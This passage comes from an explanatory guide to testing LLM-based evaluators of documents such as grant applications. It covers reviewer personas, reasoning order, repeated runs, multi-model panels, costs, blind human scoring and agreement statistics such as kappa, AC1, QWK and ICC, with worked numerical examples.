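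Chen and colleagues describe the control as having no specified role, but its prompt specifies "a very strict reviewer" and warns against giving uniformly high scores. The PhD student's prompt contains neither instruction. Some of the increase may therefore come from removing the instruction to be strict, and the study can't show the effect of any role compared with no persona. The differences between models are more convincing, since all three received the same prompts. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* similarly found that two set-ups differing only in the model disagreed 36.5% of the time on ambiguous questions. An organisation that changes models therefore needs to retest its personas.

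General research on expert personas gives little reason to expect a large improvement. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, ran nine open-weight models on 27 tasks with known answers, including maths, law and biology. They set out three things that a persona should do:

- An expert in the subject should do at least as well as the model with no persona.
- Irrelevant details, such as the expert's name, should make no difference.
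- Relevant details should matter in the expected direction, so that an expert in the right field does better than one in the wrong field.

Expert personas helped or made no significant difference in 78 to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. But giving Gemma 2 27B the persona of an expert in a very narrow field lowered its accuracy in 22% of tasks and raised it in half as many. Across all the models, each step towards a more specialised expert raised accuracy by only about 0.8 percentage points.

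Irrelevant details were a bigger problem. When the researchers told the models that their name was, for example, Gustavo or Fatima, or that their favourite colour was green, accuracy could fall by almost 30 points. That was the worst result among the names and colours tested, so a typical name does much less damage. But an organisation that invents a name for its reviewer can't know in advance how much damage it will do. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant details helped only the largest ones in the study, those with at least 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

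These tasks all had correct answers, which reviewing usually doesn't. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, used open-ended questions instead. GPT-4o mini answered 1,140 questions in fields such as medicine, law and finance, with and without an expert role, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which ones had used a role. The average score was 4.390 with no role and 4.382 with the best method of choosing one. That method raised the score for depth of expertise from 3.64 to 3.92 but lowered clarity from 4.90 to 4.55. Accuracy was 4.05 without a role and 4.01 with one.

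The role mostly changed the style of the answers, making them longer, with more caveats and technical terms. This helped a little with requests for advice and hurt with requests for an explanation. The judge was also a model, so "depth" may partly mean sounding like an expert. A funder could have the same problem if an "expert" persona wrote more impressive comments without finding more of the flaws in a proposal.

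### Hiding evidence from the reviewer

A more unusual approach is to give each reviewer incomplete information. *InnoEval* (Qiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that evaluates research ideas by searching for related papers, web pages and code. The system then picks five reviewers at random from a set of academic personas. Each persona has a background, reviewing habits and separate scores for familiarity with the three kinds of evidence. The system uses these scores to decide how much of each kind to hide from the reviewer. For example, a reviewer who scores 8 out of 10 for papers doesn't see 20% of the papers found.

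Hiding a random 20% of the evidence from each of five reviewers may let them correct each other, whereas reviewers who all see the same evidence are likely to make the same mistakes. However, a reviewer may call an old idea new if the one paper showing that it is old was hidden. A single reviewer would miss that paper one time in five, while the chance that all five miss it is 0.2^5, or about 1 in 3,000. The reviewers who did see the paper help only if the final decision takes their evidence seriously instead of just averaging the scores.

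Qiao and colleagues tested InnoEval on 217 ideas taken from papers submitted to two machine learning conferences. It was 75.6% accurate at predicting whether the conference had accepted each paper, against 65.4% for the best competing system. Performance fell when they removed the personas. They also compared reviews from different personas with the same number of reviews without personas, a comparison missing from ReviewerToo. Using personas gave better results, which kept improving as the number of reviews rose, while the gains from repeating the evaluation without personas levelled off.

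A model given a single persona, however, ranked groups of ideas worse than a model given none. Qiao and colleagues' explanation is that one persona only replaces the model's bias with the persona's. This fits the ReviewerToo results, where individual personas added little but the panel added a lot. An organisation that can run only one review per document has little reason to assign the reviewer a persona.

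(The main test removed the personas completely, so it doesn't show whether hiding evidence helped or whether the different backgrounds were enough. InnoEval also does far more searching than most evaluators. It takes about half an hour per idea.)

### Comparing a persona with no persona

An organisation can test a persona by comparing an evaluator that has it with a control that differs only in having no persona. Both should use the same documents, criteria, document format and scoring scale. A control told to be a "very strict reviewer", as PeerCheck's was, still has a persona. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that some earlier studies of expert personas had no persona-free control, which makes those studies' results hard to interpret.

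The comparison should cover both the average score and the ranking. Suppose a funder tries two personas on five applications, with a cut-off of 4.0:

| Application | No persona | Strict persona | Theorist persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.8 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| B | 4.5 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| C | 4.2 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| D | 3.9 | 2.9 | 4.5 |
| E | 3.6 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Average | 4.2 | 3.2 | 4.2 |

The strict persona keeps the order the same but lowers every score by a point, so nothing passes. Moving the cut-off to 3.0 would restore the original result, with A, B and C passing. The theorist leaves the average unchanged and still passes three applications, but D replaces C. The rank correlation between the theorist's scores and the control's is only 0.30. A funder that checked only the average or the number of passes would think the theorist had made no difference.

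This shows what each persona changes but not whether the change is an improvement. To find that out, the funder should compare both the persona's and the control's scores with the same experts' scores. If the theorist ranks the applications more like the experts than the control does, it may be worth keeping. If it only raises or lowers the scores, the funder can adjust the cut-off instead.

A practical test could go as follows:

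1. Choose documents that include plenty of borderline cases, since almost any persona can separate an excellent proposal from a terrible one.
2. Run the control more than once to see how much its scores vary without any change to the prompt. A persona's effect has to be larger than this to mean anything.
3. Run each persona on the same documents and compare its average, its pass rate and its ranking with the control's. Count refusals and missing scores separately.
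4. Change an irrelevant detail in the persona, such as the reviewer's name, and run it again. If the scores move by more than they do between repeated runs, remove the detail or drop the persona.
5. Read some of the reviews to check that the model followed the instructions.
6. Choose the persona on one set of documents and confirm the result on another.

Reading the reviews is necessary because a model doesn't always follow its assigned persona. *TADDLE* (2026), which presents a tool for spotting poor AI-written reviews, asked a model to write reviews with particular defects, such as bias or unsupported claims. It had people label the results from the text alone, since the model might have ignored the instruction and written a sound review, or made mistakes while playing a competent reviewer.

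The second set of documents guards against choosing a persona that did well only by chance. If a funder tries 13 personas on 100 applications, one will probably look better than the control even if none is better. The funder should keep the control unless the chosen persona also beats it on applications that weren't used to choose it.

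## Choosing a reasoning strategy and the number of runs

After setting the criteria and any persona, an organisation has to decide what the model should write before it gives a score and how many times to run it on each document.

### What the model writes before the score

A language model writes one token after another, and each new token can depend only on the prompt and what the model has already written. The order of the output therefore matters. The main options are:

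- Score first, then justify. The model writes a 4 and then explains it. The explanation can't have shaped the score, because it didn't exist yet.
- Reason first, then score. The model writes out strengths and weaknesses, and the score can draw on them.
- Follow fixed steps. The prompt sets the order of the work, for example finding the sample size, checking the calculation behind it and only then scoring.
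- Think at length. A reasoning model, trained to work through a problem before answering, first writes a long working text. Providers often charge for this text at the same rate as the answer.
- Draft, criticise and revise. The model writes a review, looks for faults in it and then writes a new version.

The order in which a model writes its score and its reasons can affect the score. In an early experiment, Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024, *LLM as a Scorer*) had four OpenAI models rate 25 sets of machine-written dialogues from 1 (no issues) to 10 (severe problems). One version of GPT-4 gave harsher scores when it wrote its reasons first (an average of 5.34) than when it wrote the score first (3.26), even though the reasons were similar. A newer version of GPT-4 scored about the same either way (7.54 and 7.69).

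The researchers didn't compare any of these scores with human ratings, so the experiment shows that the order can shift scores, but not which order is more accurate. All four models are also long out of date. Reasoning first is still the better default, because an applicant who asks why they got a 3 should get reasons that could have affected the score.

### Thinking and non-thinking judges

Later studies tested how much reasoning helps by switching it on and off in the same model. Qwen3, a family of open-weight models, has a "thinking" mode that makes this easy. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, used three small Qwen3 models to choose the better of two chatbot answers, and showed every pair in both orders. These are the percentages of correct choices without and with thinking, where guessing would give 50%:

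| Task | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 64.0 → 83.0 | 86.5 → 93.0 | 95.1 → 96.1 |
| Difficult chat | 44.5 → 46.6 | 46.6 → 60.1 | 60.1 → 78.8 |
| Safety | 47.8 → 48.1 | 71.6 → 71.7 | 84.2 → 87.7 |
| Maths and coding | 51.5 → 70.3 | 65.8 → 86.9 | 77.1 → 96.1 |

Thinking raised all three models' scores by about 20 points in maths and coding, where a judge can check an answer step by step. On difficult chat, it helped the largest model most and the smallest hardly at all. Thinking used 1.3 to 4.3 times as much computation, depending on the model and task.

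The exception was safety, where a written rubric raised the largest model's accuracy from 84.2% to 95.3%. With thinking, the model reached only 87.7% and used more computation. Judging safety mostly means applying a policy, so giving the model the policy helps more than having it reason at length without it. The same may be true of a funder's eligibility rules.

*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison using Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on three sets of paired answers. The non-thinking judges also had to write a short explanation before the verdict, so the comparison was between brief and lengthy reasoning. The gains were again largest in maths and coding. They were small on safety and factual knowledge, and thinking sometimes made the judge worse. In the individual cases the researchers examined, long reasoning helped when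 the judge had to verify something, changed little when the better answer was obvious, and did harm when it brought in irrelevant considerations.

With the 4-billion-parameter model, thinking used 3.4 to 11.2 times as many tokens as answering without thinking, depending on the material. To reduce this, Zhang and colleagues trained a small program to predict which comparisons needed thinking. On material like the program's training data, this approach was at least as accurate as thinking every time and used about half as many tokens.

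A funder could make a rougher version of this choice by criterion. Long reasoning is worth using to check whether a sample-size calculation supports the proposed number of pupils, but probably not to check whether the proposal names a reading test.

Both studies used small models and short answers with a known preferred choice, so neither shows that thinking helps a model judge whether a 20-page research plan is feasible.

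### Criticising a draft

A model asked to find mistakes in its own review may be persuaded by the reasoning that led to them. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) compares how models judge whether answers to factual questions are correct when they see the answer alone and when they also see the reasoning behind it.

In one set of 500 questions, only 23.2% of the answers were correct. Qwen3-8B passed 57.8% of the answers when it saw them alone and 88.0% when it also saw the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed fewer answers when it saw the reasoning, 18.8% instead of 43.0%. Its verdicts became more accurate overall, although it also rejected more correct answers. But when the reasoning came from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, every judge passed more answers.

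Qwen3-8B also judged its own answers immediately after writing them, and passed about 49% of the wrong ones. When it judged the same answers separately, it passed about 42% of the wrong ones without the reasoning and about 49% with it. The reasoning therefore seems to have misled the model whether or not the model had just written it.

The judges in this study had to give a verdict without reasoning first, and judges that could reason might do better. Still, a funder that uses a critic should probably withhold the draft's score and overall argument from it. The critic could receive the application and a list of the draft's claims, and look for a passage that supports or contradicts each claim. ReviewerToo's metareviewer did something similar when it discarded unsupported claims. None of these studies tested this arrangement on long documents, so the funder would have to check that the revised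 reviews were better than the drafts.

### What repeated runs can fix

A model's output varies between runs mainly because software picks each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At 0, the software almost always picks the most probable token. People often choose 0 because it makes scores more repeatable, but a repeatable score can still be wrong.

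*The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (Frohn, 2026) varied the temperature, the number of runs and the amount of reasoning separately. The data were 900 short conversations from Khan Academy, an online education organisation, in which high school students explained their maths answers. Models marked each conversation on two or three yes-or-no criteria, and the reference was the majority decision of three trained raters. The table gives Cohen's kappa for each model's agreement with that reference. The first three columns of results are from runs with the least reasoning that each model allowed.

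| Model | One run, temperature 0 | One run, temperature 1 | Majority of seven runs, temperature 1 | One run, high reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.564 | 0.750 | 0.761 | 0.742 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.668 | 0.756 | 0.767 | 0.763 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.708 | 0.701 | 0.714 | 0.763 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.714 | 0.713 | 0.720 | 0.771 |

Seven runs cost seven times as much as one and raised kappa by at most 0.013, which was not statistically significant. Each model's answers varied so little between runs that voting could change little. Temperature 0 gave much worse results for the two smallest models and made almost no difference to the others. The study doesn't establish why, so an organisation can't assume the same would happen with its own documents. The result is still a good reason to test more than one temperature.

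More reasoning improved accuracy on average, but not at every step. For both Nano and Mini, kappa was about 0.05 lower with low effort than with no reasoning. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 0.794 at low effort and did not improve with more reasoning. The conversations averaged about 15 to 22 words, so there was much less to reason about than in a grant application.

A small calculation shows why extra runs stop helping. Suppose an evaluator's scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.6, and are also 0.5 too high on average. If the random errors are independent, averaging *n* runs divides their standard deviation by the square root of *n*. It does nothing to the bias. The last column combines the two by squaring them, adding the squares and taking the square root:

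| Runs | Random error | Bias | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

Three runs give most of the available improvement, and no number of runs brings the error below 0.50.

Random variation between runs may be small in practice. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score 977 Brazilian student essays three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Variation between runs made up only 7.8% of the total variation in scores, while differences in how severe the models were made up 16.7% and disagreements between models about particular essays another 14.3%. Averaging ten runs would reduce the 7.8% to less than 1% but would not reduce the other two. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 also had little effect on severity, changing the average score by no more than 9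 points for any of the 11 models tested.

Averaging scores over several runs can also separate tied documents, much as G-EVAL's weighted scores did. Many documents will tie if the evaluator gives only whole numbers.

### Panels of different models

Running several different models should help more than running one model several times, because different models may not make the same mistakes. Frohn cites a study by Xue and colleagues on short written answers, in which a vote over five runs of the same model improved agreement with people by less than 1%. A vote among five different models improved it more, although agreement stayed modest.

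How much a panel helps depends on how far the models share their errors. If each of *k* models has errors with standard deviation *s*, and the errors of any two models have a correlation of *r*, then:

standard deviation of the average error = *s* × √((1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) / *k*)

With five models, an *s* of 0.6 and independent errors (*r* = 0), this gives 0.27, the same as for five runs above. With a correlation of 0.5 it gives 0.46, and using a hundred models would only reduce that to 0.43. Any bias that all the models share is in addition to this.

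Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, tested panels on 1,000 essays by American students, which human raters had scored from 1 to 6. They measured agreement with the human scores by QWK:

| Scorer | QWK |
|---|---|
| Typical single model (median of 18) | 0.481 |
| Best single model, GLM-5.2 | 0.604 |
| Median score of the three best models | 0.594 |
| Median score of the five best | 0.584 |
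| Median score of 17 models | 0.535 |

No panel beat the best model, because all the models made the same kind of mistake. Scores of 2, 3 or 4 made up 97% of the models' scores, compared with 85% of the human scores. Essays that people had given a 6 got an average of 4.00 from the models, so a panel's median would still be about 4. On 36 essays, at least two-thirds of the models were two or more points away from the human score.

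The panel of 17 did beat the typical single model. A panel therefore gives some protection to an organisation that doesn't know which model is best, although testing the models on its own documents would probably work better. Averaging the three best models helped more after Rangel and Davalos used 100 human-scored essays to rescale the results. The three-model average then reached 0.621, against 0.538 for the best single model, also rescaled. Part of that gap arises because averaging whole-number scores produces values between them, which gives more places to redraw the boundaries between grades than one model's scores do.

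The pattern was similar in physics. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), five models marked 771 exam questions. Their combined marks were wrong by an average of 21.6% of the available marks, compared with 20.2% for the best model and 25.0% for the worst. The combined marks were slightly more accurate than the models were on average, but an organisation that knew in advance which model was best would have done better using it alone.

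Errors in the same direction are the hardest for a panel to remove. For most of the judges in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), between 97 and 99.5% of the errors on six writing traits were scores below the human one. In Sunkavalli's study, 11 of the 12 models were harsher than the human reference. Averaging all 12 would hide the 219-point gap between the harshest and the most lenient, but the panel would still score essays about 88 points too low by that reference. (The human scores came from websites where students submit practice essays, so they may not be the right standard.)

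Agreement within a panel is also weak evidence that its members are right, because five models that all give an application a 4 may be making the same mistake. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) found that models tended to agree with each other more than human raters did when scoring German students' answers in economics and medicine.

Baumartz and colleagues use "ensemble" to mean choosing the best combination of model and prompt for each criterion, rather than averaging several models' scores. This is a reasonable way to use models with different strengths, but, as with personas, a funder needs to confirm its choices on a second set of applications.

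### Cost against accuracy

More expensive models don't reliably perform better. Among the models that Rangel and Davalos priced, Kimi-K2.6 wrote an average of 1,862 tokens per essay, cost $7.20 per 1,000 essays and reached a QWK of 0.493. Gemma-4-31B wrote 62 tokens, cost $0.29 and reached 0.578. Comparing two different models doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, but it shows that long reasoning doesn't always make up for a poor choice of model. In the Khan Academy study, with both models run without reasoning, GPT-5.4 Nano agreed with the raters more closely than the full GPT-5.4 and cost $0.27 per 1,000 calls instead of $3.22.

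With long documents, much of the cost comes from reading the text. At the GPT-5.4 prices in Frohn's study, $2.50 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, suppose an application has 20,000 tokens and the review has 500:

| Set-up | Cost per application | Cost for 1,000 applications |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 5.75 cents | $57.50 |
| One run with 4,000 tokens of thinking | 11.75 cents | $117.50 |
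| Five runs without thinking | 28.75 cents | $287.50 |
| Five runs with thinking | 58.75 cents | $587.50 |

Scoring five criteria in separate requests would multiply these figures by up to five, but they would still be tiny compared with the 9,000 hours of expert time in the first section's example. A funder can therefore try every set-up in the table, but the human scores it needs to find out which is best are scarce. Rangel and Davalos similarly conclude that a few dozen locally scored essays are a better use of resources than a larger model.

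Time can matter more than money when people are waiting for feedback. Rangel and Davalos cite a system in which several model agents discuss each essay. It agreed with human raters more closely than a single prompt did, but took 1.7 minutes per essay, compared with 0.6 seconds for the single prompt. That delay wouldn't matter in a grant round lasting months.

The funder can reasonably start with one model that reasons before it scores, run once per criterion. It can then run a few dozen applications five times each to see how much the scores vary. If they typically vary by 0.1 and the cut-off is 4.5, an application at 3.6 doesn't need another run, but one at 4.4 might. Extra runs can show which side of the cut-off the evaluator's average falls on, but only a comparison with human reviews can show whether that average is too high or too low.

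## Collecting human reviews and measuring agreement

An organisation can compare an evaluator with people only if both have scored the same documents. The cheapest source is often its own archive. A funder, for example, already has reviewers' scores for past applications, given before there was an evaluator to influence them. However, the model's training data may include the outcomes of past cases. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) tested a model only on recent cases from the European Court of Human Rights because they had found that models memorise older, well-known ones. A funder that publishes its awards online should likewise use applications decided after the model's training data ends.

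If the archive has no usable scores, the organisation needs new reviews. Two three-hour reviews of each of 300 applications would take 1,800 hours, so the documents are worth choosing carefully.

### Choosing the documents

The core of the sample should be a random selection of the documents that the organisation normally receives. Otherwise it can't estimate how often the evaluator would agree with people in normal use. *IncompeBench* (2026), a test of music search systems, uses a standard formula for the number of items needed:

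n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / e²

Here *p* is the expected agreement rate and *e* is the margin of error. If *p* is 0.5, the value that requires the largest sample, and *e* is 0.05, the required sample size is 385. With a sample of that size, the measured rate will be within about five percentage points of the true rate 95% of the time.

The margin is much wider for failing documents because there are fewer of them. If 15% of applications fail, a random sample of 100 contains about 15 failing ones. If the evaluator catches five of these, its measured catch rate is 33%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 58%. The funder should therefore add more failing applications to the random sample.

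The sample should also include borderline cases. *AURA-Eval* (2026), which tests whether AI agents act safely, compared the verdicts of five model judges with human ones. When all five judges agreed, their verdict matched the human one in 37 of 38 cases. When they disagreed, the most common verdict matched in only 29 of 46. A sample of only easy cases would have overstated how often the panel agrees with humans.

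Failing documents can be found among past rejections or by using the evaluator's own scores. If the scores are used to choose the sample, the agreement rate needs to be weighted by each group's share of all documents. Suppose an evaluator passes 900 of 1,000 applications and fails 100, and people review 50 from each group. They disagree with 2 of the 50 passes and 20 of the 50 fails, so the agreement rate in the sample is 78%. But passes make up 90% of all applications, so the estimated agreement rate for the full 1,000 is 0.9 × 96% + 0.1 × 60% = 92.4%.

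*A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) sampled equal numbers of images at each score its model judge had given, then had people score them. Without correcting for this equal sampling, the estimate of the judge's bias was off by more than 0.38 points for one of the set-ups it compared.

In the funder's example, the 2 wrong passes represent about 36 applications, nearly as many as the 40 represented by the 20 wrong fails. The estimate of 36 is very rough because it rests on only two documents. A funder worried about weak applications getting through therefore needs plenty of human reviews of applications the evaluator *passed*, even though most will turn out to be fine.

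### Getting independent scores

At least two qualified people should score each document without seeing each other's scores or the evaluator's. They also need the same criteria and the same pages as the evaluator. In *Tiny Moves* (2026), the human raters worked from the exact prompt given to the model. If reviewers read a whole application and the evaluator gets only two sections, some of the disagreement between them will come from the missing pages.

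*The Personalization Mirage* (2026) is a good model for the rest of the procedure. Its human annotator labelled 400 items in shuffled order and couldn't see the judge's label, the judge's reasoning or the name of the model that had produced the text. Shuffling is important when the evaluator's scores determine the sample, because 50 fails in a row would reveal the scores to the annotator.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured the effect of omitting this precaution. They recruited 410 people online to label quotes from community conversations with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. Five people labelled each quote, and the majority decided its final labels. Some groups saw GPT-4's suggested labels, while a control group did not.

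The researchers scored GPT-4 against the human labels using F1, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the control group and 0.79 against people who had seen its suggestions, although its labels were identical in both comparisons. The control group applied one theme, "basing decisions on data", to 4 quotes, while people who had seen the suggestions applied it to 19. The suggestions didn't save time.

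These were online workers doing a subjective task, and expert reviewers may be harder to sway. But an organisation has little reason to take the risk when it can collect the human scores first, as DocuEval requires.

Some researchers avoid blind scoring because it is tedious. *RobustMAD* (2026), which tests models that inspect products for defects, would have needed experts to give each answer five separate scores. It instead showed them GPT-5's score and explanation and asked whether they agreed. This measures whether experts find a score acceptable, and they may accept one they would not have given themselves. A funder short of reviewers' time would learn more from blind scores on fewer documents or fewer criteria.

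The organisation should check how well its reviewers agree with each other before it looks at the evaluator's scores. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), two human annotators labelled 90 items using only the abstracts of astronomy papers. Their agreement was only slightly better than chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.17). The paper concludes that the labels need redesigning, with fewer categories and conditions that people can check, and that researchers should measure human agreement before they score any judge. A funder whose reviewers agree this little should rewrite its criteria, because there isn't yet a stable human judgment for the evaluator to match.

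### Keeping individual scores and holding documents back

The organisation should keep every reviewer's score as well as the average or majority. Averaging cancels out some of the reviewers' quirks, so an evaluator will usually agree more closely with the average than with any one person. In the image study, the judge's kappa was between 0.53 and 0.58 with each of four annotators but 0.73 with their majority. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that, across many models, using the human majority instead of individual people raised agreement by an average of 0.08 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure that can handle more than two raters.

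If the evaluator agrees more closely with the average of three reviewers' scores than one reviewer agrees with another, the averaging may explain the whole difference, so the result doesn't by itself show that the model is better than a person. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) reports a result like this and gives averaging as the likely reason. If the funder keeps individual scores, it can measure the evaluator's agreement with each reviewer and compare that with the reviewers' agreement with each other.

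Evaluators need to set aside part of the human-labelled sample for a final test before anyone adjusts the prompt. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) used 540 hand-labelled examples to revise its judge's prompt until the scores matched the labels well, then tested the judge on another 108. Only those 108 give a fair estimate of how well the judge matches people, because the prompt was adjusted to fit the other 540.

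The test documents stay useful only if nobody adjusts the prompt to suit them. If the funder checks its results on them, changes a sentence in the prompt and checks again, it is tuning on them too. Scored examples in the prompt must come from the documents set aside for tuning, and two versions of a resubmitted application belong on the same side of the split.

### Agreement on pass or fail

Suppose a person and an evaluator each pass or fail 100 documents:

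| | Evaluator passes | Evaluator fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passes | 80 | 5 | 85 |
| Human fails | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Percent agreement is the number of matching decisions divided by the total, which is (80 + 5) / 100 = 85%. An evaluator that passed every document without reading it would also get 85%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this as follows:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

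The person passes 85% of documents, the evaluator passes 90%, and they agree on 85%. If their decisions were unrelated, both would pass 0.85 × 0.90 = 76.5% and both would fail 0.15 × 0.10 = 1.5%, so chance agreement is 78%. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) = 0.32. If each had passed half the documents, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 85% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70.

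Kappa indicates a problem here, but the counts are needed to identify it. The evaluator passed 10 of the 15 documents that human reviewers failed, so it missed two thirds of the failing documents. It also failed 5 of the 85 documents that reviewers passed, or 6%.

Anyone reporting a comparison should therefore publish all four counts. *CheckerBench* (2026), which used Claude Opus 5 to judge the work of coding agents, reports them for six comparisons between Claude and people. In one, Claude and the people agreed on 89 of 100 items. The counts also show that Claude answered yes on 7 of the 37 items where people had answered no.

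#### When few documents fail

Kappa also depends on the share of documents that are bad. An evaluator that passes 90% of good documents and fails 90% of bad ones has a kappa of 0.80 if half the documents are bad, but only 0.43 if 5% are. A kappa measured on a sample with extra bad documents therefore won't match the kappa in normal use.

Some researchers switch to Gwet's AC1, which calculates chance agreement differently. For pass/fail decisions, it averages the shares of documents that the two sides pass, here 87.5%, and sets chance agreement at 2 × 0.875 × 0.125 = 21.9%. For the table above, AC1 is 0.81, while kappa is 0.32. The higher score makes the evaluator look excellent, even though it misses two thirds of the failing documents. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites simulations in which AC1 was steadier than kappa on small, lopsided samples, but also a warning that AC1 can't simply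 replace kappa because it uses a different model of chance.

*Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) examines models that decided which papers belonged in a review of research. In some reviews, nearly every decision went the same way. The researchers measured agreement between models with AC1 and also counted the relevant papers that each model wrongly excluded. They point out that two models can have similar F1 scores even though one excludes many more relevant papers.

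Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend the average of two rates, the share of good items that a judge passes and the share of bad ones that it fails. The evaluator in the table gets (94% + 33%) / 2 = 64%, and one that passed everything would get 50%. (These two rates, called sensitivity and specificity, can also help an organisation correct its results.)

They compare two judges on 1,000 chatbot responses, 83 of which broke a safety rule:

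| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 63 of 83 | 47 of 83 |
| Acceptable responses wrongly flagged | 133 of 917 | 69 of 917 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 90% |
| Kappa (calculated from the counts) | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Balanced accuracy | 81% | 75% |

Judge B has higher accuracy and kappa, but judge A has higher balanced accuracy. Collot and colleagues call A the better judge, which suits their purpose of comparing how often different chatbots break the rules. For an organisation checking documents, the better choice depends on how serious each kind of mistake is, because A catches 16 more violations than B but raises 64 more false alarms.

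#### The gap across 21 judges

*Reliability without Validity*, published in June 2026, measured the gap between raw and chance-corrected agreement for 21 models. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons from 2023, the models matched the human choice 79 to 85% of the time, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51, an average gap of 38.6 points. The average gap was about 24 points on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, and about 10 on RewardBench, where each pair has a preferred answer.

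The paper attributes the gap between percent agreement and kappa to chance, but chance can't explain all of it on MT-Bench. The best model there, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with people 84.9% of the time. If "A wins", "B wins" and "tie" were equally common, chance agreement would be one third and kappa would be 0.77, but the paper reports 0.51.

Ties probably explain the rest of the gap. The raw figure excludes every comparison that a person called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. In the original MT-Bench study, GPT-4's agreement was 66% with ties included, which would give a kappa of about 0.49 if the three verdicts were equally common. RewardBench's human labels have no ties, and its gap is close to what chance alone would produce.

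The usual advice to report kappa is sound, but checking which documents an agreement percentage leaves out is just as important. A funder, for example, could inflate its percentage by dropping applications on which the reviewers disagreed.

### Agreement on scores

Scores on a scale need other statistics, because a difference of one point is less serious than a difference of four. In these formulas, *n* is the number of documents:

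| Statistic | Formula | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | Matching scores / n | How large the disagreements are |
| Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) | 1 − (sum of squared differences / the sum expected if the scores were paired at random) | Whether the problem is harshness or a wrong order |
| Rank correlation (Spearman's) | 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1)), if there are no ties | Scores that are all too high, too low or too close together |
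| Intraclass correlation (ICC) | Variance between documents / (variance between documents + variance between raters + remaining variance) | Why agreement is low, which may only be that the documents are alike |
| Mean signed error | Sum of (evaluator score − human score) / n | Errors in opposite directions, which cancel out |

The ICC in the table is the "absolute agreement" version. The "consistency" version leaves out the variance between raters, so it is not lowered when one rater is harsher than another. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both. If the consistency version is clearly higher, one rater is systematically harsher.

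In the next example, three invented evaluators score five applications from 1 to 6. The first is harsh, the second gives scores that are too close together, and the third ranks some applications in the wrong order.

| | Human | Harsh | Narrow | Misordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 3.5 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | 6 |
| E | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| QWK | – | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
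| ICC, absolute agreement | – | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| ICC, consistency | – | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Rank correlation | – | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Mean signed error | – | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Passes with a cut-off of 5 | D, E | E | E | D, E |

All three evaluators have the same QWK, but they need different corrections. Adding a point to every score would fix the harsh evaluator, and stretching the scale would fix the narrow one, but no rescaling can fix the misordered one. With a cut-off of 5, the misordered evaluator is the only one that passes the right applications, but it is also the only one that would pick the wrong application if the funder had money for just one award.

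The right statistic therefore depends on how the organisation will use the scores. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* makes this point about ratings of attractiveness and similar traits. Someone who only wants the highest- and lowest-rated faces can ignore differences in severity between raters, but someone who selects faces above a fixed score can't. Similarly, a funder can ignore these differences if it ranks applications, but not if it uses a pass mark.

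Real scores can also look good on most of these measures and still be biased. In *ChatGPT-generated rehabilitation programs in sports physiotherapy*, two experts each gave 20 ratings to exercise programmes written by ChatGPT. They agreed exactly on 13 ratings and were within one point on 19. QWK was 0.83 and the ICC was 0.84, both good by most guidelines. But the second expert scored 0.40 points higher on average, enough to move some programmes across a fixed pass mark. With only 20 ratings, the plausible range for the ICC was also wide, from 0.52 to 0.94.

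#### Why correlation is not enough

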